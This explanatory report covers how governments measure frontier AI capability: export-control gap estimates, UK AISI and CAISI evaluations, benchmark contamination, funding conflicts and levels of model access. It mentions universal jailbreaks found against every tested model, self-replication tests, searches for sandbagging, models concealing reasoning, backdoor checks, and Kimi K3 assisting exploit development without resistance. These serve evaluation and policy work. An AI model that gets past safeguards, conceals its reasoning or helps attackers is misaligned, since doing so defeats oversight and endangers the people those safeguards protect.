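# Public measurement of AI capability: why governments lack their own benchmarks and what an agency would need

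## What it means for a government to measure AI capability

Public measurement of AI capability means finding out what advanced AI systems can do, on a government's behalf and by methods its officials can check. Governments routinely make such measurements in other fields. Statistical offices, for example, combine thousands of prices into one inflation figure, which ministries and central banks use in planning. For AI, officials still rely mostly on figures from the companies that build the systems and from a few nonprofits, though some public testing bodies now publish their own results.

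### A decision that needs a number

The figure matters for US export controls on AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 chip and others of similar or lower power, and began deciding them case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sales will not cause a shortage for American customers, and an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country.

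Those conditions concern the chip, its supply and its buyer, but not whether the sales leave the United States ahead in AI. To judge that, an official needs an estimate, with a margin of error, of how many months separate the best Chinese models from the best American ones on the same tests. The official also needs some idea of how the sales would change that gap.

Published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models disagree. CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US standards agency NIST, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) says the lag was about two months on DeepSeek's own figures. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI)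 put the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American work. The ChinaTalk estimates are closest to what the export official wants, because they separate the current lead from the lead under a different policy.

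A difference of a few months can matter a good deal in this argument. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". But no measurement can settle how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington what counts as far ahead and got no clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that numbers are useful but do not drive decisions. That is a fair warning against expecting too much of a measurement agency, but the number is still needed, because without it an official who did name a minimum lead could not tell whether the country still had it. The decision also remains open, since Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026,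 describes American controls as at a crossroads between deal-making with China and strict enforcement.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *capability evaluation* is a structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do. It may use a benchmark, experts who probe the model, or a trial with human participants. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

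A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on many models. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Kimi K3's score means little without the others for comparison.

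*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. A model trained on a test's answers may get every question right and still fail a new test of the same skill. The usual defence is a *held-out test*, whose questions the tester keeps from developers so that models cannot have trained on them. CAISI built a held-out test called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

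Gaps between scores on public and held-out tests can look suspicious, but they need careful interpretation. DeepSeek V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, but by 34 points on PortBench, a held-out test. Contamination could produce that pattern, but so could a harder test. The results of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, support the second explanation, because its score fell from 73 percent to 41, a similar drop to DeepSeek V4's from 74 to 44.

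A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On PUMaC 2024, a mathematics contest, the four models in CAISI's comparison all scored between 93 and 96 percent, with DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 tied for the highest score. On CAISI's combined scale, which draws on all its benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4. CAISI equates every 200 points with a threefold increase in the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high (3^2.3). An official who saw only the mathematics result would conclude that GPT-5.5 had no lead.

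Two competent testers can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, because scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. *Elicitation* means getting the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools and computing budget. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings, including maximum thinking. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark, to check that errors in its own set-up weren't lowering the model's performance. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. CAISI used a simple one, in which the model reasons, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and carries on. NIST acknowledges that CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, scaffolds and budgets differ.

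A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human, a unit that non-specialists can picture. One test of Kimi K3 simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest models completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one, so the strongest models meet a 50 percent success threshold on this task but Kimi K3 does not. Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths.

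### Capability, safeguards and effects on society

The Kimi K3 evaluation also shows why a government has to distinguish capability from safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The two institutes tested the American closed-weight models with their system-level safeguards off to find the most they could do, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. The 76.2 percent figure therefore measures ability rather than what a criminal with a subscription could obtain. Kimi K3, by contrast, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance, The Decoder reports. A weaker model with no working safeguards may well be the more urgent problem for the police, and a capability ranking alone would not show that.

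AI's effects on society must be measured separately. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model's success there does not show how many real companies it could break into or how many attacks will happen. To estimate those, a government needs incident reports, records of losses and data on who uses which systems. A finance ministry worried about jobs would need different data. Capability testing is still useful, and it is the earliest of the three measurements because a tester can examine a model before anyone has used it.

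### Access and independence

As a working definition, a *government-accessible benchmark* is one that officials can run on a model of their choice, inspect in full and rely on without the benchmark owner's permission. PortBench meets the definition for the US government, because CAISI wrote it. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that CAISI also used, is a more doubtful case. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps those tasks from the public, and an agency can presumably keep using them only while the foundation agrees.

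Access does not guarantee independence, which comes down to four questions:

- Who writes the test?
- Who runs it?
- Who pays?
- Who decides on publication?

FrontierScience, one of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's comparison, sets olympiad and doctoral-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology. CAISI, a public agency, ran it and published the scores on a government website, but OpenAI developed the benchmark and two of the four models compared. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 79 percent. The results don't suggest that the test favors OpenAI, since DeepSeek V4 scored 74 percent, the same as OpenAI's smaller model and higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Still, a company that writes a science test chooses which kinds of problem count as science, and an agency cannot detect a skewed choice from the scores.

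Who selects the benchmarks can affect the result as much as who writes them. DeepSeek's two-month lag was measured on benchmarks that DeepSeek had picked, whereas CAISI committed to its suite beforehand so that it could not choose tests by their results. The January chip rule already sets a usable standard for financial independence by barring the testing laboratory from holding a financial interest in any party to the sale. Outside testers often have the least independence over publication, because the companies they examine can silence them with nondisclosure agreements.

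A public agency has interests too. NIST and the bureau that writes the export controls both belong to the Commerce Department. CAISI's estimate of how far China lags is independent of DeepSeek, but it comes from the same department as the export controls and may make them look like a success or a failure.

### Where the idea came from

The case for a standing public capacity of this kind goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The paper argued that governments learned about AI by convening experts, and that this slow, haphazard process left them unprepared for each new application. It also drew a distinction, kept by later writers, between measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which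 repeats the measurement over time to show changes.

They wanted governments to monitor AI systems already in use, including their biases and potential for harm, as well as the development of new capabilities. NIST had shown that monitoring deployed systems was feasible when, in 2019, it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Governments could follow new capabilities through research papers, benchmark results, and inputs such as data and computing power. Where no good measure existed, they could create one.

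Whittlestone and Clark were fairly firm that governments should set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as datasets and indexes, in-house. Governments could contract out parts of the work, especially where it needed more technical expertise. Keeping the core in-house would tie the results to policy, build up skilled public staff and reduce dependence on third parties.

They advised starting small, because they feared a measurement body that never quite connected with the officials who needed it. Of their eight suggested pilots, only two bear directly on what systems can do: competitions to measure progress in policy-relevant fields, and funding for better assessment methods in commercially important ones. The others would

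- survey datasets for the groups they leave out;
- compare national research strengths;
- follow the use of AI for particular work tasks;
- record cases of harm;
- track adoption by sector;
- track who controls talent, data and computing power.

The paper makes its case with examples and includes no costings or trial. It would have given governments no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer has. That limit now looks too strict, because no ordinary customer could have repeated the Kimi K3 comparison, which depended on American models with their safeguards off. Clark's employer is among the companies that a public programme would test, which is a reason to read the limit with some care. The paper also predicted that, without public investment, private money would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests, a warning that has more force now.

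Two years later the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which the British government supported, took up the proposal and examined what existing monitors were missing. Its survey found annual reports that dated quickly, an incident database that relied on news stories and user submissions, and a catalogue of large models that relied on developers' voluntary disclosures. Developers were disclosing less; OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, withheld the model's size, the computing power behind it and how the company had assembled its training data.

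The institute was cautious about benchmarks because contamination could inflate scores, outsiders often could not reproduce them, and good performance on a set of tasks did little to show the consequences for different parts of society. It thought governments could help to shape benchmarks and press for regular publication of the results. It saw legal power as the state's particular advantage, because a government can compel standardised reporting and receive commercially sensitive information that no nonprofit would get. It therefore proposed three pilots, in which Britain would set up a national repository of AI harms and failures, collect data on the use of computing power, and ask developers for notice before large training runs.

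None of the three is a test of a model, but notice of a training run gives an agency time to prepare one. Here the institute went well beyond a customer's view of a model, which Whittlestone and Clark had thought sufficient. It suggested that the law could require developers to share information about systems above a certain level of risk if they would not volunteer it.

### The parts of a measurement programme

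A government that wants to turn these proposals into regular capability estimates can begin with what public bodies, companies and nonprofits already measure. It then needs:

1. access to the models, including *pre-deployment access*, which is an evaluator's use of a model before its release, and the means to run tests on them;
2. tests that stay valid as models improve and as questions leak;
3. a method for turning many scores into an estimate of overall capability;
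4. forecasts, since policy takes longer to make than models do;
5. an institution to do the work;
6. rules on publication that protect the agency from the companies it tests and from its own government;
7. staff, money and computing power.

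## What governments measure today, and why they depend on companies and nonprofits

### Who produces the figures

Most of the AI capability figures that ministers and legislators quote come from developers. A company that releases a major model usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the company's tests, the scores and the remaining risks. The company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Nonprofits supply much of the rest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates time horizons, Epoch AI tracks benchmark scores and the computing power behind models, and the ARC Prize Foundation produces the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, combines benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other subjects into an Intelligence Index.

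Government testers use the same suppliers. In December 2025 the British government released the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of what the leading systems could do. The institute ran most of the tests itself, but it estimated the gap between open and closed models from Artificial Analysis and METR data. It also borrowed METR's method for time horizons and used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models whose developers don't disclose it.

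### What Britain tests

UK AISI began testing in November 2023 and had examined more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute tests cyber skills, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, abilities that could help a model escape human control, the strength of safeguards, and some effects on society, such as persuasion and emotional dependence. Its methods range from automatically graded questions to trials with human participants.

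In most of the automated tests, a model attempts each task ten times, and the institute averages its success rates across all the tasks. To get a standard error, the institute divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would be eight percentage points, so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better. The standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the model would have scored higher with a better set-up.

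| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% completed (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% completed (early 2023) | over 60% |
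| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts (2022) | 60% above |

The biology row is less dramatic than it looks, because the experts scored only 38 percent, so a model 60 percent above them scores about 61 percent. The self-replication row covers 11 of the institute's 20 tasks. Models did best on the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

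A trial with human participants comes closer to measuring what a security official would want to know. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a virology protocol, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute judges feasibility with a ten-point rubric, which it validated by testing selected protocols in a laboratory.

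The institute found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that gets past safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. The effort required varied widely. An expert broke one model's safeguards in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The institute also searched over 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming in tests, and found none.

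These capability scores are probably too low. Two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, and UK AISI acknowledges that it does not always do such work. It also often cannot fine-tune the models, and it gives them less computing power than they could use.

The institute leaves AI's wider economic and environmental effects out of the report. It also names no models or companies, because it wanted to show trends rather than rank products. An official can learn from the report that the most advanced AI has improved, but not which companies improved it, so the report is little use for buying a system or setting an export rule. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the findings will inform policy decisions but doesn't specify any.

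UK AISI intended to publish regular editions, but in October 2026 its website still featured the first. It has published newer results separately. One of them, the four-to-seven-month gap for open-weight models on cyber tasks, uses the institute's own measurements in place of borrowed data. The institute also found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete autonomously was doubling every few months, faster than before. The 2025 report had put the doubling time at eight months at most.

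### The American, European and international bodies

CAISI, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, has a narrower remit. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and checks them for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It also writes guidelines and argues abroad against regulation it considers burdensome. The page's list of duties does not mention persuasion, emotional dependence or loss of control, all of which UK AISI studies, or jobs.

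The centre has to promote American AI as well as measure it. In March, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) gave it five areas of focus: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, supporting secure deployment, protecting American AI from adversaries, and tracking competition with China. Only the last is mainly about measurement. CAISI has largely stopped publishing its assessments of models, but it still produces guidance. In November it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Uplift* is the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it.

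CAISI also works through private firms. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American data company, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale withholds the data from AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. DualChem covers a subject the government cares about, but it would count as government-accessible only if CAISI can run and inspect it without asking Scale.

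The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Under the AI Act, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies do this testing and report to the Office, so much of its information comes from their own measurements, although the Act also allows it to evaluate models itself. The four risks do not include general ability, one country's lead over another, or effects on employment.

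Ten governments and government bodies share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The Network has held meetings and run joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) tried out tests of AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

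Its February 2026 note, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, shows how far agreement has got. Members agree that evaluators should

- decide what they want to find out before they start;
- choose between testing a model's best performance and its ordinary use;
- publish enough detail for others to repeat the work;
- check transcripts for faults and give margins of uncertainty;
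- state the main findings in language that non-specialists can follow;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Members have not agreed on whether to start with a theory of how a capability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, or how much to disclose. They also have not agreed on how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. The note does not commit members to a common set of tests, so two of them could follow it and still publish scores that are not comparable.

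The Network went further in July 2026 with its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make results comparable, elicitation and record-keeping. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide is meant to support third-party evaluators, so here governments are helping outsiders do the measuring. In an accompanying piece, the French institute, INESIA, sensibly advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision a result might change and to ask what result would change it, which few public testers have visibly done.

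### Why governments have not built more

Governments depend on AI developers partly because developers hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. Developers can refuse access to their models, and so can the government of the country they work in. In September 2026 UK AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation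 again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology could not assume such arrangements were permanent.

Still, developers' control of their models explains why public results arrive late or understate what a model can do, but not why most governments own so few tests. UK AISI tested its 30-odd systems on voluntary terms, and open-weight models can be tested without anyone's consent. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) attributes the companies' continued cooperation to the quality of the institute's tests, though as its director he has reason to think well of them. More importantly, a government can write a test before it has access to any model. UK AISI's private chemistry and biology sets contain over 280 questions each.

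Commercial secrecy is a second possible explanation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that competition keeps much knowledge about frontier capabilities inside the companies. Briefings to policymakers are infrequent and tend to be general and sanitised. But IFP also says that information already public tends to circulate among experts and not between agencies. Secrecy cannot be the cause of that, and fixing it requires somebody in government to read the results and pass them on.

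Competition also encourages companies to publish the scores on which they do well, as DeepSeek did with the benchmarks it had picked. Officials therefore have plenty of scores, but fewer unfavorable ones.

The economics of measurement better explain why governments depend on companies and nonprofits. A published benchmark score is a *public good*, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and its supplier cannot easily shut anyone out. Whoever builds the test pays for it, while every ministry, investor and journalist can read the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. With AI, philanthropists and developers did pay. Their free scores make a public programme look like duplication to a finance ministry, and the better those scores are, the harder it is to argue for a public programme.

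Private suppliers cover some questions better than others, however. IFP concedes that industry already excels at evaluating general capability, and its plan for CAISI gives that work few staff. IFP is concerned with questions that no customer pays to have answered, such as whether AI systems already running in the government's classified infrastructure contain vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, and whether foreign models contain backdoors. It wants a team that can "produce answers the market won't". This is the most useful form of the public-good argument, because it shows where public money would add something.

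The theory also needs adjusting for held-out tests. Anyone can see the scores for free, but the questions lose value once they are public, so the owner has to restrict access to them. Ministries can therefore see the scores but cannot run or inspect the tests themselves. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind their capabilities, and that closing the gap requires public, standardised testing tools. Taylor set up CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company.

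Politics makes this harder. The American centre opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and, according to IFP, focused it more on national security and foreign developments. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the post then had no permanent holder. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, and the international network dropped "Safety" from its name that December.

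Renaming an agency need not interrupt a series of measurements, and both countries kept testing cyber and biological capabilities through the changes. Political turnover instead damages commitments that last longer than a government's term, such as repeating one test for ten years. It can explain why public measurement is fragile, but hardly why there was so little of it to begin with. The supply of free scores seems a more likely cause of that.

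### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a public release, because the model could greatly strengthen an attacker's hacking abilities. According to IFP, in the days that followed the White House hastily set up a task force across several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. IFP concludes that the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching this level.

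The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American banks and power plants, had the most obvious need for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model but no access to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this on 21 April, citing two sources, and said that some other agencies were already using the model. IFP says that CISA still lacked access weeks after the release. State officials were no better placed. On 28 April, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) passed on Anthropic's own account of the model.

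Access improved slowly. In June, technology chiefs at federal agencies told Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that they had no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos. Later that month, Defense One (2026) wrote that CISA had been about to get access the week before. Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, wrote that CISA was reportedly using the model to scan government code for bugs by early July.

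A good part of the failure had little to do with measurement, although IFP, which wants a larger CAISI, comes close to treating the episode as proof that governments need their own benchmarks. A better test would not have settled either of two disputes over access to Anthropic's models. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported on 16 April that the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while it negotiated for the model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, in June after the White House imposed limits.

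Four months before the release, UK AISI had already published a graph showing a steep rise in AI cyber abilities and announced the first model to complete tasks that usually require ten years of experience. But officials could not have predicted the size of the next step from that graph. It showed task length doubling every eight months, and extending that trend from one hour in mid-2025 gives only two to three hours by April 2026. UK AISI has since found that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

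Measurement would have helped most in the weeks before release. An agency that had already tested the model could have told CISA and the Treasury which attacks the model could carry out, how reliably, and against what defences, and both could have begun planning before the bank chiefs arrived. The agency would have needed early access, tests ready to run, and a duty to pass the results to the departments concerned. IFP's account suggests that all three were missing.

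### What dependence costs

Governments that use other people's tests also let those people choose the subjects. Software and mathematics suit a benchmark well because a computer can mark the answers cheaply, and developers have a further reason to test coding because they sell coding tools. Researchers have less reason to write tests on tax fraud, benefit claims or the maintenance of old government software. UK AISI also chose a subject when it decided to build tests around national security, but Parliament can question the minister responsible.

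The choice of private measure can change the answer to a policy question. When UK AISI estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones in 2025, the Artificial Analysis index gave four months and METR's time horizons gave eight. The institute suggested that trailing developers might be tuning their models for well-known benchmarks, or that open models might have more trouble with long tasks. If the first explanation is right, four months understates the lag in general ability, but if the second is right, both figures could be correct for different kinds of work. The institute did not control the tests, so it could not easily vary them to find out which explanation was right.

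Owners can also revise or retire a test whenever they like, often for good reasons, such as leaked questions or models reaching the top of the scale. But UK AISI's four-month figure came from version 2.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, and an official who repeated the calculation on a later version might get a different gap only because the index had changed. When statistical offices change the basket of goods behind an inflation figure, they run the old and new versions side by side and publish the link between them, which private benchmark owners have no obligation to do.

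Funding from developers creates a different problem, and FrontierMath is the best-known case. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced the score of its new o3 model. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake, especially towards the mathematicians who had written the problems.

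None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI created the held-out set so that it could check scores independently. But outsiders in November 2024 had no way of knowing that there was a conflict of interest to ask about. When OpenAI announced o3's score, it had paid for the test, could read most of it and had run it itself. A ministry can allow for such a conflict, for example by waiting for results on the held-out problems, but not if a contract keeps the conflict secret.

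### The case for relying on outside evaluators

Many experts in the field think governments should not try to replace outside evaluators. *Benchmarks Matter*, the ARC Prize Foundation's recommendations to the White House, says that research laboratories, independent organisations, universities and open-source communities already have expertise in benchmarks. It recommends that the government use these groups "rather than build from scratch", and fund them as the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA fund other research. It argues that such partnerships keep evaluations credible and adaptable.

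Governments have benefited from relying on outside groups. METR developed the time-horizon method, and UK AISI adopted it. Outside developers also built scaffolds for software tasks that reliably beat simple ones. In late 2024, the best of them raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent. A government that did everything itself would have had both ideas later, if at all. Several independent testers are also more likely to catch errors than a single official body whose figure everyone feels obliged to quote.

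Testers need independence from political pressure as well as from companies, and nonprofits are better protected from that pressure than government bodies. AP reports that CAISI staff were asked in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money. Outside evaluators such as METR do not answer to a president or lose their director when the government changes, so they can keep publishing if an official body stops.

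Private benchmarks are best at measuring general capability, as IFP accepts, so a public agency that began there would assign scarce experts to the work that needs them least. UK AISI seems to have reached a similar view. It gives away Inspect, its testing software, which companies, academics and other governments use.

The ARC Prize Foundation would be a natural recipient of the funding it recommends, so its proposal calls for some caution. The proposal is also more supportive of government expertise than the phrase about building from scratch suggests. The foundation asks for a dedicated government office, perhaps inside NIST, whose experts would maintain a portfolio of important benchmarks, coordinate the work of different agencies and write regular reports for policymakers. IFP expects outsiders to do much of the research on testing for backdoors. Both organizations agree that the government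 needs people who can choose, interpret and question tests, but they disagree mainly about how many of the tests those people should write.

Some measurements are easier to contract out than others. A contractor could estimate how many months separate American and Chinese models, provided that the government fixed the tests in advance and had the right to repeat them. It would be harder for a contractor to judge whether an agency can safely use a particular model on its own records, because the answer depends on confidential data and the agency's own software. Testing AI systems on classified networks for weaknesses requires people with security clearance, and probably a public body to supervise them.

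Timing matters as much as secrecy. A nonprofit tests the models that interest it, when it has the staff and the developer agrees. It has no duty to produce results before a licensing decision or during an attack on a power grid, and a minister has no right to demand them. A government can contract for some testing on demand, but it needs staff who know which tests to order.

IFP also asks at what level of capability open-weight models would pose an unacceptable biological risk. Evaluators inside or outside government can estimate how much a model helps a novice, as UK AISI did with its virology trial. Deciding how much help is unacceptable is a political judgement, and officials who have never seen how testers produce such an estimate are poorly placed to make it.

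## Getting access to models and running the tests

An agency needs access to a model before it can estimate what the model can do. The version it gets and how it runs the tests can both change the result considerably.

### What each level of access shows

An evaluator with a public account sees what every customer sees. This is the right access for finding out what an ordinary user, including a criminal, can get from the product today, but it is poor for measuring capability, because a model that refuses a task fails just as one that cannot do it does. The developer can also change the model or its filters without notice, so an evaluator who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different product. Every question also passes through the developer's servers, where logs could expose a held-out test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the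 EU examines models, lets officials require a developer to turn off logging that would track their work.

A pre-release interface is the same kind of connection, opened before the public gets access. It reveals little more about the model, but gives the evaluator time to warn the people who will have to deal with the consequences. The evaluator also needs to know which version it has, since developers may keep changing a model until they release it. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the saved state of the finished model.

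When three AI companies first promised Britain early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone warned in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that early access would not give the government enough foresight. Nobody can tell from using a model how much computing power went into it, or what the developer found in tests that the government lacks the expertise to run. Early access also begins only when the model is nearly finished. They proposed that companies report on their training runs, including computing power and all evaluations, ideally at least a month before training starts and again a month before release. In 2025, UK AISI still used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute where developers had not disclosed it.

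An evaluator learns much more about dangerous capabilities from a version of the model with reduced safeguards. *System-level safeguards* are separate programs around the model, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, and a developer can switch them off for a trusted tester. *Model-level safeguards* are the model's trained tendency to refuse, which is harder to remove because it is part of the model. If only the system-level safeguards are off, some failures in a cyber test may still be refusals rather than a lack of capability. An agency also needs to test the version that customers get.

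*Reasoning traces* are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI gave METR the raw traces for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can use them to see why an attempt failed, whether the model reached a correct answer by a forbidden route, and whether the model suspected a test. But a trace is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with not training against these traces, because doing so would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on what a developer tells them about its training.

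*Model weights* are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. An evaluator with the weights can keep the test questions private, ensure the model doesn't change between tests, and retrain it or remove its refusals. The weights don't reveal the training data, so the evaluator cannot search that data for leaked test questions. Companies with closed models have strong commercial and security reasons not to share their weights. In practice, public testers have the most complete access to open-weight models, which are usually not the most capable ones.

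Even evaluators who have a model's weights can't see from them what happens inside the company. In November 2026 the EU's AI Office asked for expert advice on *embedded evaluation*, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* suggests that they might see deployment logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. The idea is at an early stage. The Office planned a workshop for January 2027, and its questions include how long evaluators should stay and how to resolve disputes about what they may examine.

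### Voluntary access in the United States and Britain

CAISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It said developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

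This access is deep, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson describes the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements as memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions rather than legally enforceable duties. CAISI's announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withdraws.

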